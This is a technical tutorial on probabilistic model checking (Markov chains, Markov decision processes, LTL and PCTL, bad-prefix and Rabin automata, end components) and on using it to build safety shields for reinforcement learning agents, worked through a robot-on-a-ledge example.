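# Probabilistic model checking and the synthesis of safety shields

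## What a model checker computes and what a shield does with it

Model checking uses exhaustive computation to check whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formally stated requirement. Probabilistic model checking extends this to systems with random behaviour, such as a radio link that loses messages or a robot that sometimes slips, and computes how likely the system is to violate the requirement. A shield uses these probabilities while the system is running. It sits between a decision-making program, called the agent, and the agent's environment, and it blocks or replaces actions that are too risky.

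Every model-checking problem has a model, a requirement and an answer. The requirement is usually a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In the classical case the answer is yes or no. In the diagram of the process in Baier, Katoen and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking*, the checker also returns a counterexample with a "no". This is a behaviour of the model that breaks the requirement, and an engineer can follow it step by step to the fault. A model checker covers all the behaviours of the model, including those nobody thought of trying, while testing covers only some of the behaviours of a system.

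When the model contains probabilities, the model checker can compute a number, such as the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand, an example from *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues. It can also give a yes-or-no answer by checking whether the number stays below a bound.

The standard textbook is Baier and Katoen's *Principles of Model Checking* (2008). Its first nine chapters cover the modelling of concurrent systems, two temporal logics and the algorithms for checking them, ways of shrinking a model, and systems with clocks. Chapter 10, the last, covers probability and takes up about 160 of the book's 975 pages. It treats Markov chains first, then a temporal logic with probability bounds, then models in which an agent's choices alternate with chance. Forejt and colleagues refer readers to it for the theory and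 proofs behind their own tutorial. The book is several years older than the first shields, but chapter 10 already contains the computation that a probabilistic shield uses.

### States, labels and runs

A state describes the modelled system at one moment, in as much detail as the model has. Each state has a set of labels, called atomic propositions, which are simple facts such as "crashed" or "delivered" that hold in some states and not in others. Requirements refer to labels, so the same requirement can apply to many models. A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a possible successor of the one before. A system that stops also fits this definition, because its last state can repeat forever.

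In a Markov chain, chance alone determines the run. The chain consists of a set of states S, a starting state, a labelling, and a function P, where P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t in one step. For each state s, the values P(s, t) over all t add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the chain reached it.

Baier and colleagues use a small chain for a radio link. From "start" the chain moves to "try". From "try" it moves to "delivered" with probability 0.98 and to "lost" with 0.02, and from "lost" it goes back to "try". How likely is delivery? Multiplying probabilities along whole runs is no help in general, because an infinite product can shrink to zero for every single run, even though one of the runs has to happen. The way round this, which Katoen, in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, explains informally, is to begin with finite pieces.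 Take all the infinite runs that share a beginning s₀ s₁ … sₙ. This set, a cylinder set, gets the probability

P(s₀, s₁) × P(s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ).

The probabilities of other sets of runs follow from those of the cylinder sets. The probabilities of sets that do not overlap add up, even if there are infinitely many of them, and the complement of a set has 1 minus its probability. For the radio link, two beginnings lead to delivery within five steps, one with no loss and one with a single loss, and their total probability is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996. Without a time limit, any number of losses can come before delivery, so the probability is 0.98 × (1 + 0.02 + 0.02² + …) = 1.

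The model still contains a run in which the link loses the message on every attempt. A classical model checker, used to check whether the message always arrives eventually, would correctly return that run as a counterexample. A probabilistic model checker would assign the run probability 0. Which result an engineer wants depends on whether the losses are random or could be caused by someone jamming the link.

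Katoen's example is Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's procedure for simulating a six-sided die with a fair coin. The chain has 13 states, some of which form loops, so it is not obvious that the six outcomes are equally likely. The direct path to the outcome "four" has probability 1/8, and each extra turn round the loop multiplies this by 1/4. The total probability of a four is therefore 1/8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1/6.

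### A robot on a ledge

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. In each state an agent chooses one of the available actions, and the state and action together determine the probability distribution of the next state. P now takes three arguments, and P(s, a, t) is the probability of moving to t when the agent takes action a in state s. Every state has at least one available action. If no state has more than one, the MDP is just a Markov chain.

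For example, a robot that has to cross a ledge can be modeled with four states: the entrance, the ledge, the goal and the crash. In the first two, the robot can move carefully or fast.

| State | Action | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance | careful | ledge 0.98, crash 0.02 |
| Entrance | fast | ledge 0.90, crash 0.10 |
| Ledge | careful | ledge 0.50, goal 0.49, crash 0.01 |
| Ledge | fast | goal 0.90, crash 0.10 |

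Goal and crash are final states, so the robot stays in them with probability 1. They are labelled "goal" and "crash", and no other labels are needed. Careful movement on the ledge is slow, so half the time the robot is still on the ledge after the step and has to choose again. The robot's owner accepts a probability of at most 0.15 that a crossing from the entrance ends in a crash. This number is the risk limit, λ.

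The table alone does not determine the probability of a crash, which also depends on how the robot on the ledge chooses its actions. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives the example of a person who picks one of two coins and tosses it. One coin is fair, and the other lands tails with probability 5/6. The probability of tails is undefined until we know how the person picks. Assuming that both coins are equally likely to be picked would add information that the model does not contain.

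A policy, also called a scheduler, strategy or adversary, is a rule that assigns a next action to every finite history of the system. The name "adversary" reflects the fact that in verification the choices are often made by an unknown environment or by the order in which parallel programs run, rather than by an agent that anyone controls. In Katoen's lectures a policy always picks one definite action, while Forejt and colleagues also allow it to assign a probability to each available action. A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, as in "fast at the entrance, careful on the ledge". The policy "careful for the first step on the ledge and fast after that" is not memoryless, because the robot has to remember whether it has already taken a step there.

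Once the policy is fixed, no choice remains, and what is left is a Markov chain. Its construction is a little odd at first sight, since the states of the new chain are the histories of the old model. Let ρ be a history that ends in state s, and let σ(ρ)(a) be the probability with which policy σ picks action a after ρ. The chain then moves from ρ to the longer history "ρ, action a, state t" with probability

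σ(ρ)(a) × P(s, a, t).

Suppose the robot has just reached the ledge and its policy picks fast with probability 0.4 and careful with probability 0.6. The chain moves to the history that ends in "fast, crash" with probability 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, and to the one that ends in "careful, crash" with probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Because histories keep growing, this chain is infinite even though the MDP has four states. If the policy is memoryless, merging all histories that end in the same state reduces the chain to the size of the MDP. In either case, the runs of the MDP under the policy correspond one to one to the runs of the chain. We can therefore use cylinder sets to assign probabilities to these runs, as we did for the radio link, so "the robot crashes at some point" has a definite probability under a given policy.

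Take the policy that moves fast in both places. Only two beginnings lead to a crash. The robot crashes at the entrance with probability 0.10, or it reaches the ledge with 0.90 and crashes there with 0.10. In total,

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

The policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so it crashes with probability 0.19. This breaks the limit of 0.15, which applies to the whole crossing, even though neither step has a crash probability above 0.10.

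In the terms of model checking, the model is the table and the requirement is that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.15 whatever policy it follows. The policy "fast in both places" is a counterexample, so the requirement does not hold. Because there are infinitely many policies, a model checker computes two numbers for each state instead of checking every policy. The minimal risk is the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from there, and the maximal risk is the highest. Every policy is acceptable if the maximal risk at the entrance is within the limit, and none is if the minimal risk there is above it. Otherwise, some policies are acceptable and others are not, and something has to keep the agent from following the unacceptable ones.

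### The agent and its shield

In many applications the policy comes from reinforcement learning. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The algorithm does not need the transition probabilities in advance, but the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

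A robot that starts with no knowledge of the ledge has to move fast and crash to learn that moving fast ends in a crash one time in ten. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to guard against unsafe behaviour. A designer can build penalties for it into the reward, give the algorithm a separate cost to keep low, or block unsafe actions just before the agent takes them. Penalties make unsafe actions rarer but don't guarantee safety, even after training. The third method, called shielding, applies from the first training step.

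A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues find pre-shielding simple to add when the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and awkward when it doesn't. A post-shield works with almost any agent but can confuse the learning. If the robot chooses "fast", the shield substitutes "careful", and the reward is credited to "fast", the algorithm learns something false about fast movement. Crediting the reward to the action the robot actually carried out fixes this.

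The same arithmetic as before gives the effect on the ledge. Suppose the agent always wants to move fast, and a shield replaces "fast" by "careful" at the entrance but lets it through on the ledge. The probability of a crash falls from 0.19 to

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118,

which is within the limit. The agent has not changed at all. Nor did the shield need any insight into how the agent reaches its decisions, and this is much of the appeal when the agent is a neural network too large for anyone to verify. All the shield needs is a model of the environment and a safety requirement, and it can leave out of the model whatever has no bearing on safety. In the running example of Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone, the air temperature and even the drone's destination can go.

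It is harder to say why the shield should block that action rather than another, and different kinds of shield use different criteria. The earliest shields, which guarded hardware and software controllers before shields were used in learning, allowed no violations. On the ledge, such a shield would block every action, since even careful movement at the entrance can end in a crash. Probabilistic shields block an action only when its risk is too high. Designers also want a shield to be permissive, which means it should change the agent's behaviour only as much as safety requires.

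Könighofer and colleagues show the trade-off between safety and permissiveness in a simulation of the drone. It flies over a grid with buildings, and in each cell there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it off course. They trained it without a shield and then with shields that tolerated a crash risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps. Stricter shields led to fewer crashes during training. The unshielded drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings, and the drone with zero tolerance flew all the way around them. The drones with tolerances of 0.03 and 0.05 flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther away from them. These two also learned faster and earned more reward than the other two. One small grid is weak evidence about learning speed in general, and Könighofer and colleagues note that a restrictive shield can slow learning by keeping the agent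 from exploring.

All of these numbers hold only for the model. If rain makes the ledge slippery and fast movement there now ends in a crash with probability 0.30, a shield built from the old table still allows the fast step. The crossing for which the model gave a crash probability of 0.118 then has a crash probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.314, more than twice the limit.

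## Writing safety requirements in temporal logic

The requirement for the ledge has two parts. "The robot crashes at some point" is true or false of a single run, and "with probability at most 0.15" limits the total probability of the runs on which it is true. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about single runs. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probability bounds, and its formulas are true or false of states.

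### Formulas about a single run

The simplest LTL formula is a label, such as "crash". It holds on a run if the run's first state has that label. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→) combine formulas as in ordinary logic. Two more operators refer to later states. Let s₀ s₁ s₂ … be a run, and let ψ and χ be formulas.

- X ψ, "next ψ", holds if ψ holds on the run that starts at s₁.
- ψ U χ, "ψ until χ", holds if χ holds on the run that starts at some state sₖ, and ψ holds on the runs that start at each of the states before it.

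The number k can be 0, so an "until" formula is true if χ holds at the start. The formula is false if χ never holds, even if ψ holds forever. "Eventually ψ", or F ψ, is short for "true U ψ". "Always ψ", or G ψ, is short for ¬F ¬ψ, which means that ψ never fails. Baier and colleagues write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

| Formula | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|
| X crash | It crashes on its next step. |
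| G ¬crash | It never crashes. |
| F goal | It reaches the goal eventually. |
| ¬crash U goal | It reaches the goal and does not crash on the way. |

On the ledge, F goal and ¬crash U goal hold on the same runs because a crash is final. They would differ if a crashed robot could be righted and go on to reach the goal. From the entrance, G ¬crash and F goal differ only on the run where the robot stays on the ledge forever, which satisfies G ¬crash but not F goal.

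The order of nested operators matters. If the robot had a battery, G F charged would mean that the battery is full infinitely often. F G charged would mean that from some moment on it stays full.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A requirement is a safety property if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Baier and Katoen define this using bad prefixes, which are finite sequences of labels that cannot be extended to satisfy the requirement. Formally, a requirement is a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates it begins with a bad prefix. For G ¬crash, any finite sequence that contains a crash is a bad prefix, and the minimal ones end with the first crash.

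G ¬crash is an especially simple safety property because we can detect a violation from the current state alone. Baier and Katoen call such a property an invariant. Their example of a safety property that is not an invariant is the requirement that a cash machine pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. Whether the state "paying out" violates this requirement depends on the states before it.

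Any finite history can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. F goal is a liveness property because a robot still on the ledge after a thousand steps may yet reach the goal. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who calls it meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, since only an infinitely long observation could answer the question. Lamport writes that people actually want a program to finish within, say, 100 years. They prove that it finishes "eventually" to avoid timing assumptions.

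Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. For example, a bad prefix for "the robot reaches the goal within ten steps" is ten steps without reaching the goal.

The distinction between safety and liveness matters for any device that enforces a requirement while the system is running, because the device has only the history so far and some control over the next step. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, which the device can try to block. It may need to act earlier, since the robot can reach a position where every available action might complete a bad prefix. A liveness property has no such step, so the device can allow every action and never detect a violation, yet the infinite run can still break the requirement.

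The definition of a bad prefix treats every sequence of labels as possible, so "entrance, crash" is not a bad prefix for F goal, even though crashes are final in the model and the robot will therefore never reach the goal. A device could also force the robot to move fast after, for example, twenty careful steps, but it would then be enforcing a deadline for leaving the ledge, which is a safety property.

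Baier and Katoen point out that a system can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. If the robot could wait at the entrance, waiting there forever would satisfy G ¬crash. Most tasks therefore need both a safety property and a liveness property. A theorem in Katoen's lecture shows that every requirement on single runs is a combination of one of each. The formula ¬crash U goal, for example, combines "no crash before the goal" with "the goal eventually". A shield can help prevent crashes, but the agent generally has to reach the goal itself.

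### On every run, or with probability one

The radio link delivers its message with probability one, although on one possible run it loses the message forever. Repeated tosses of a fair coin behave the same way. The probability that heads comes eventually is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Yet the coin lands tails forever on one run, which has probability zero. F heads therefore holds with probability one, or "almost surely", but not on every run, or "surely". Similarly, a robot that always moves carefully leaves the ledge with probability one, although the run on which it stays there forever is possible.

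Katoen (2011) proves in *PCTL Expressiveness* that, in a Markov chain, G a ("always a") has probability one exactly when it holds on every run. If some run violates G ¬crash, the crash comes after finitely many steps. The probability of that prefix is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and the probability of never crashing is therefore below one. The same argument covers every safety property, since every violation begins with a bad prefix. Checking whether a safety property holds with probability one therefore requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities.

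The exact probabilities can matter for "eventually", at least in infinite models. Katoen's example is a random walk on the states 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the walker moves away from 0 with probability p and towards it otherwise. If p is 1/4, the walker reaches 0 with probability one from any state. If p is 3/4, a walker who starts at 1 reaches 0 with a probability of only 1/3. Computation tree logic (CTL), the older logic that PCTL extends, uses "on every run" and "on some run" instead of probability bounds, so the truth of its formulas depends only on which moves are possible. The possible moves are the same for both values of p, so no CTL formula is equivalent to "reaches 0 with probability one" in all Markov chains.

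In finite Markov chains, a CTL formula can express that something eventually happens with probability one. For repeated coin tosses, the formula means that on every run heads remains possible as long as it has not come up. Conversely, Katoen shows that PCTL formulas whose only bounds are "probability one" and "probability above zero" cannot express that something eventually happens on every run.

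### Bounds on probability

PCTL has two kinds of formula. State formulas, Φ, are true or false of a state, and path formulas, φ, are true or false of a run. The grammar is

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p[φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

where a is a label, ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a number from 0 to 1, and k is a whole number. A path formula can occur only inside the operator P, and a complete requirement is always a state formula. The step-bounded until, U≤k, has the same meaning as U, except that the second formula has to become true within k steps. F and F≤k are abbreviations as before. "Always" comes from the complement: P≥0.85[G ¬crash] is another way to write P≤0.15[F crash].

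The requirement for the ledge is P≤0.15[F crash]. Adding a step bound can change the result. At the entrance, P≤0.15[F≤1 crash] holds because no first step has a crash probability above 0.10, but P≤0.15[F≤2 crash] fails because two fast steps lead to a crash with probability 0.19.

On an MDP, a bound applies to all policies. P≤0.15[F crash] holds in a state if the probability of a crash from there is at most 0.15 under every policy. To check this, the model checker finds the highest crash probability under any policy and compares it with the bound. For a lower bound, such as P≥0.85[F goal], it uses the lowest probability of reaching the goal. Katoen notes that in a finite MDP some policy reaches the highest probability and some policy reaches the lowest.

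Negation therefore works differently than in a Markov chain, where exactly one of P≤0.15[F crash] and P>0.15[F crash] is true. At the entrance, P≤0.15[F crash] is false because the policy that always moves fast exceeds the limit. P>0.15[F crash] is also false, because a robot that moves carefully at the entrance and fast on the ledge crashes with probability 0.118. The formula ¬P>0.15[F crash] means that at least one policy stays within the limit. This is the condition a shield needs, whereas verification checks whether all policies stay within the limit.

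Engineers often want the probability itself rather than a true or false answer. The model checker PRISM accepts the query Pmax=?[F crash] and returns the maximum probability of a crash, here 0.19. Forejt and colleagues point out that this takes no extra work, because the checker has to compute the probability anyway. Such a query can't be nested inside another formula, because the outer formula would need a true or false value for each state.

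### From the leaves to the root

To check a PCTL formula, the model checker first parses it into a syntax tree. The leaves are labels or "true", each inner node is a larger subformula, and the root is the whole formula. The checker then works up from the leaves and computes the set of states in which each subformula holds.

The set for a label contains the states with that label. The set for ¬Φ contains the states outside the set for Φ, and the set for Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ contains the states in the sets for both Φ₁ and Φ₂. Each P operator, however, requires computing a probability for every state. The checker computes the maximum probability for an upper bound and the minimum for a lower bound, then keeps the states whose value meets the bound.

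For "next", the checker only has to add up, for each action, the probabilities of moving into states already found to satisfy the inner formula, and take the largest or smallest sum over the actions. "Until" leads to a system of equations, because the value of a state depends on the values of its successors.

Here is a nested requirement for the ledge:

P≥0.85[¬crash U P≤0.05[F crash]]

It means that, with probability at least 0.85, the robot reaches, without crashing, a state from which its remaining risk is at most 0.05, whatever it does.

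| Subformula | Values at entrance, ledge, goal, crash | States where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| crash | none needed | crash |
| ¬crash | none needed | entrance, ledge, goal |
| P≤0.05[F crash] | maximal: 0.19, 0.10, 0, 1 | goal |
| the whole formula | minimal: 0.81, 0.90, 1, 0 | ledge, goal |

The maximal risk is 0.10 on the ledge and 0.19 at the entrance, so the goal is the only state that meets the inner bound. For the outer P, the checker treats the set of such states like a new label and computes the minimal probability of reaching it without a crash. This probability is 0.81 from the entrance, again because of the policy that always moves fast, so the requirement fails there.

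The ledge fails the inner formula because the inner P again applies to all policies, including those that move fast. A robot that always moves carefully there has a risk of only 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.02. A reader could easily take the formula to be about one policy that the robot follows from start to finish. Forejt and colleagues warn that nested formulas can be subtle for this reason.

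Small numerical errors can also matter. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker check a six-state Markov chain against a requirement that a certain probability be above 0.8. The probability in the starting state is exactly 0.8, so the requirement fails there, but a rounding error in the last digit could reverse that result. In a nested formula, the next computation would then use the wrong set of states.

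The running time is proportional to the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the model. For a step-bounded until, Katoen adds a factor for the number of steps. LTL takes longer to check because the checker first translates the formula into an automaton, which can be far larger than the formula. For MDPs, Kwiatkowska and Parker give a running time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula but still polynomial in the size of the model. The doubly exponential growth matters less when the formula is short, as it is for many requirements.

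### What each logic cannot express

LTL formulas describe single runs, so they cannot express which options are still open. Baier and Katoen compare two vending machines. One selects soda or beer only at the end, after taking the coin. The other selects the drink as soon as it has the coin, by blocking one of its two buttons. Both produce the same sequences of labels, payment followed by one drink or the other, so no LTL formula over these labels holds for one machine and fails for the other. A formula about states can distinguish them, because only the machine that selects late has a state after payment from which both drinks are still possible.

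LTL also cannot express properties that require unbounded counting. For example, "the machine has never given out more drinks than it has received coins" is a safety property, but LTL cannot express it because the automaton for an LTL formula has a fixed number of states, while the surplus of coins can grow beyond any fixed number.

PCTL has a different gap, because each P can contain only one temporal operator. Suppose a robot has to visit a charging station and afterwards reach the goal, with probability at least 0.9. In LTL the event is F(charger ∧ F goal), and one bound on its probability is enough. The nearest PCTL formula is

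P≥0.9[F(charger ∧ P≥0.9[F goal])],

which has a different meaning. Say the robot visits one of two stations, each with probability 0.5, and then reaches the goal with probability 1 from one station and 0.8 from the other. The total is 0.9, as required, but the PCTL formula is false, because only one of the stations meets the inner bound. It can also be true when the total is too low. If the robot gets to a station with probability 0.9 and from there to the goal with probability 0.9, both bounds hold, but the total is 0.81. A larger logic, PCTL*, removes the restriction and allows any LTL formula inside P. Baier and colleagues check it by replacing each inner P formula with a new label, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula to solve.

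Shields usually need only a small part of these logics. Three patterns are common:

- Avoid: P≤λ[F bad]. The system should not reach a bad state, with a risk of at most λ.
- Reach-avoid: P≥p[¬bad U goal]. The system should reach its goal and avoid the bad states on the way.
- Step-bounded avoid: P≤λ[F≤k bad]. The system should avoid the bad states for the next k steps. The drone shields of Könighofer and colleagues, which limited the crash risk over the next 20 steps, are of this type.

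All of them assume that "bad" is a label on states. In the ledge example, the label is "crash". The cash machine's PIN rule has no such label, because whether a payout violates the rule depends on what happened before it. The model therefore first needs states that record whether the customer has entered the PIN.

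## Turning a formula into a set of states to avoid

An engineer could add the missing PIN states to the cash machine by hand, but a model checker can also derive them from the requirement. It builds an automaton that recognises bad prefixes, runs it alongside the MDP, and marks the combined states in which the automaton has detected a violation. The requirement about histories then fits the "avoid" pattern, with the marked states as the ones to avoid.

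### An automaton that recognises bad prefixes

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ. Whenever the system enters a state, the automaton takes that state's labels as one reading and moves from its current state q to δ(q, reading). A bad-prefix automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the readings so far form a bad prefix, so acceptance means that the property has been violated. A safety property is regular if it has such an automaton. Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, but the vending machine's rule about drinks and coins is not.

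Suppose the robot must not crash and must never be on the ledge for three readings in a row. With a new label "ledge" on the ledge state, the formula is

G ¬crash ∧ G ¬(ledge ∧ X ledge ∧ X X ledge).

The automaton only has to count consecutive readings on the ledge.

| Automaton state | After "ledge" | After "crash" | After any other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (last reading not on the ledge) | 1 | bad | 0 |
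| 1 (one ledge reading) | 2 | bad | 0 |
| 2 (two in a row) | bad | bad | 0 |
| bad | bad | bad | bad |

The automaton never leaves "bad", because no continuation can repair a bad prefix.

### The product model

A state of the product model is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. The actions in (s, q) are those available in s, and their probabilities come from the MDP:

P′((s, q), a, (t, r)) = P(s, a, t) if r = δ(q, labels of t), and 0 otherwise.

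The automaton has already received the first reading when the run begins, so the robot starts in (entrance, 0).

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, but the robot can reach only seven of them. Three contain "bad": the crash, the ledge after a third reading, and the goal reached after staying on the ledge too long. All three count as violations, so the model checker can merge them into one state. The goal without a violation is final and has risk 0. In the other three states, the robot has to choose an action. The last two columns of the table give the probability of a violation if the robot takes the action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

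| Product state | Careful leads to | Fast leads to | Risk of careful | Risk of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance, 0 | (ledge, 1) 0.98, bad 0.02 | (ledge, 1) 0.90, bad 0.10 | 0.0788 | 0.154 |
| Ledge, 1 | (ledge, 2) 0.50, goal 0.49, bad 0.01 | goal 0.90, bad 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ledge, 2 | goal 0.49, bad 0.51 | goal 0.90, bad 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The risks can be calculated from the bottom row up. On the second ledge reading, a careful step has a 0.50 probability of leaving the robot on the ledge, which is now a violation, and a 0.01 probability of crashing it, so the risk is 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. A fast step is safer, with a risk of 0.10. On the first reading, a careful step has a risk of 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.06, which is less than the 0.10 for a fast step. At the entrance, a careful step has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06 = 0.0788.

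The safest policy is therefore to move carefully at the entrance and on the first ledge reading, and fast on the second. This policy is memoryless in the product, where (ledge, 1) and (ledge, 2) are different states, but it needs memory in the original model, where the ledge is a single state.

A memoryless policy in the original model does worse. From the first ledge reading, a robot that always moves carefully has a risk of 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.265, and one that always moves fast has a risk of 0.10. The best memoryless random policy picks "careful" about one time in ten and lowers the risk only to 0.098, still well above 0.06.

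Forejt and colleagues give a general method for converting a policy for the product into one for the original model. The automaton's states become the policy's memory, δ updates the memory after each step, and the policy picks the action that the product policy assigns to the current pair of model state and automaton state. A shield for such a requirement must also run the automaton as the robot moves, because the robot's position alone does not determine which actions are safe.

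### Why the product gives the right probability

In principle, one could compute the probability of a violation without a product. Each violating run has a shortest bad prefix, and Katoen writes the probability of a violation in a Markov chain as the sum of the probabilities of these shortest prefixes. If the robot always moves carefully, there are four. It crashes at the entrance, on its first step on the ledge or on its second, or it is still on the ledge at the third reading. The sum is

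0.02 + 0.0098 + 0.0049 + 0.245 = 0.2797.

This is well above the limit of 0.15, although always moving carefully was the safest policy when only crashes counted. In general the sum can have infinitely many terms, so it is hard to compute directly. The product replaces it with the probability of reaching a set of states.

The replacement is exact because the automaton is deterministic. The readings determine each of its moves, so it adds no choices or randomness. Every run of the MDP therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability, and policies correspond in the same way. A run violates the requirement exactly when its counterpart enters a marked state. Forejt and colleagues conclude that the minimal probability of satisfying the requirement is 1 minus the maximal probability of reaching a marked state. For a shield, the useful number is usually the minimal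 probability of reaching a marked state, which is 0.0788 for the robot.

A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves for the same reading, and it accepts if at least one sequence of moves leads to acceptance. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, point out that there is then no straightforward way to define the product's transition probabilities. For example, the requirement "the toss comes up heads or tails" is always true of a coin toss. An automaton that first guesses the outcome and accepts if the guess was right accepts every run, because one of the possible guesses is always right. But if the product treated the guess as an action, the policy would have to make it before the toss and would be right only half the time, so the computed probability would be 1/2 instead of 1.

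### Automata that judge infinite runs

A shield that enforces a safety property needs only a bad-prefix automaton. Checking any LTL property, including whether the robot can keep doing its job, requires an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs.

A deterministic Rabin automaton has the same kind of states and transitions as before, but its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (L₁, K₁), …, (Lₙ, Kₙ) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair (Lᵢ, Kᵢ), the run visits the states in Lᵢ only finitely often and some state in Kᵢ infinitely often.

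In a modified example, two rooms replace the robot's goal. The robot arrives from the ledge at a dock labeled "charged". There it can stay or go into a hall. In the hall it can stay or try to return to the dock, and each attempt succeeds half the time. An automaton with two states is enough to track the battery. It is in state c after a "charged" reading and in state n after any other reading.

- G F charged (full infinitely often) has the pair (∅, {c}).
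- F G charged (full from some moment on) has the pair ({n}, {c}).

The transitions are the same for both formulas. Büchi automata have a simpler condition, which is that the run must visit at least one state from a single set infinitely often. Forejt and colleagues note that deterministic Büchi automata are too weak for LTL, since none can express F G charged. Nondeterministic ones can, but they bring back the problem with guessing.

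The product with a Rabin automaton is built the same way as before, but it has no "bad" state to mark, because acceptance depends on which states a run visits infinitely often. The model checker instead searches for parts of the product where the robot can remain forever and satisfy the acceptance condition.

### End components

An end component is a set of states T together with a non-empty set of allowed actions for each of them, such that

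- no allowed action can lead out of T, and
- the allowed actions make it possible to get from any state in T to any other.

A policy that enters T and takes only allowed actions therefore stays in T forever. In a Markov chain, the end components are the groups of mutually reachable states that no transition leaves.

The crash state is an end component by itself, but the ledge is not, because every action there can lead elsewhere. The dock and the hall are each an end component with only the action "stay", and together they form another if the robot may move between them.

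An end component of the product is accepting if its automaton states satisfy the acceptance condition. The dock with "stay" is accepting for both battery formulas. The two rooms together are accepting for G F charged, since a robot can keep returning to the dock. They are not accepting for F G charged, because a robot that keeps visiting both rooms also keeps visiting state n. The hall with "stay" is accepting for neither formula.

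Let A be the set of all states that belong to some accepting end component. The main theorem, which Baier and colleagues trace to work by Luca de Alfaro and others, is that

the maximal probability of satisfying the formula = the maximal probability of reaching A in the product.

The proof uses the fact that, under any policy, the states a run visits infinitely often and the actions it takes there infinitely often form an end component with probability one. Suppose a run takes action a in state s infinitely often, and a leads to t with probability p > 0. The probability of missing t in n such attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the run almost surely visits t infinitely often too. The actions it keeps taking therefore lead only to states it keeps visiting. Since the run keeps returning to all of these states, each is reachable from every other.

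If a run satisfies the formula, the automaton states it visits infinitely often satisfy the acceptance condition. Almost surely, these states belong to an end component, which is then accepting, so the run has reached A. A policy's probability of satisfying the formula is therefore at most its probability of reaching A, which gives one half of the theorem.

For the other half, we take a policy that reaches A with the maximal probability. On reaching A, the policy switches to choosing at random among the allowed actions of an accepting end component. The run then stays in that component and, with probability one, visits each of its states infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula. Earlier visits to states in Lᵢ don't count against the run, because there are only finitely many of them.

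For F G charged, the best policy is to move carefully until reaching the dock and then stay there. Moving carefully from the ledge carries a crash risk of 0.02, so the probability of reaching the dock is 0.98 from the ledge and 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 from the entrance. These are the maximal probabilities of satisfying the formula from those two states.

The automaton can also change which end components are accepting. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, a system can carry out a task with a safe action or a risky one. The safe action succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads back to the start. The risky action succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each, and after a failure the system can reset and try again. The formula requires that the system eventually finish for good and that it take the risky action at least once. In the product, the finished state has separate copies for runs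 with and without a risky attempt, and only the copy for runs with a risky attempt lies in an accepting end component. The maximal probability of satisfying the formula is 1, since a policy can repeat the risky action until it succeeds.

To find the minimal probability of a formula ψ, the model checker computes the maximal probability of ¬ψ and subtracts it from 1. It can reuse the automaton for ψ, because negating the acceptance condition gives a Streett automaton for ¬ψ. Baier and colleagues describe a similar search for Streett automata.

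### Finding the accepting end components

The number of end components can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so listing them all is impractical. Baier and colleagues instead use maximal end components, which are those not contained in a larger one. These never overlap, so there are at most as many of them as there are states.

The model checker finds the maximal end components by dividing the product into groups of mutually reachable states and deleting every action that can lead out of its group. These deletions may split a group, so it repeats both steps until nothing changes. For a Rabin automaton, it does this once for each pair (Lᵢ, Kᵢ), after removing all product states whose automaton state is in Lᵢ. It then keeps the maximal end components that contain a state whose automaton state is in Kᵢ.

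The removal has to come first. For F G charged, the maximal end component made up of the dock and the hall is not accepting, and a search that rejected it would miss that the dock alone is an accepting end component. Once the hall is removed, the dock is a maximal end component of its own.

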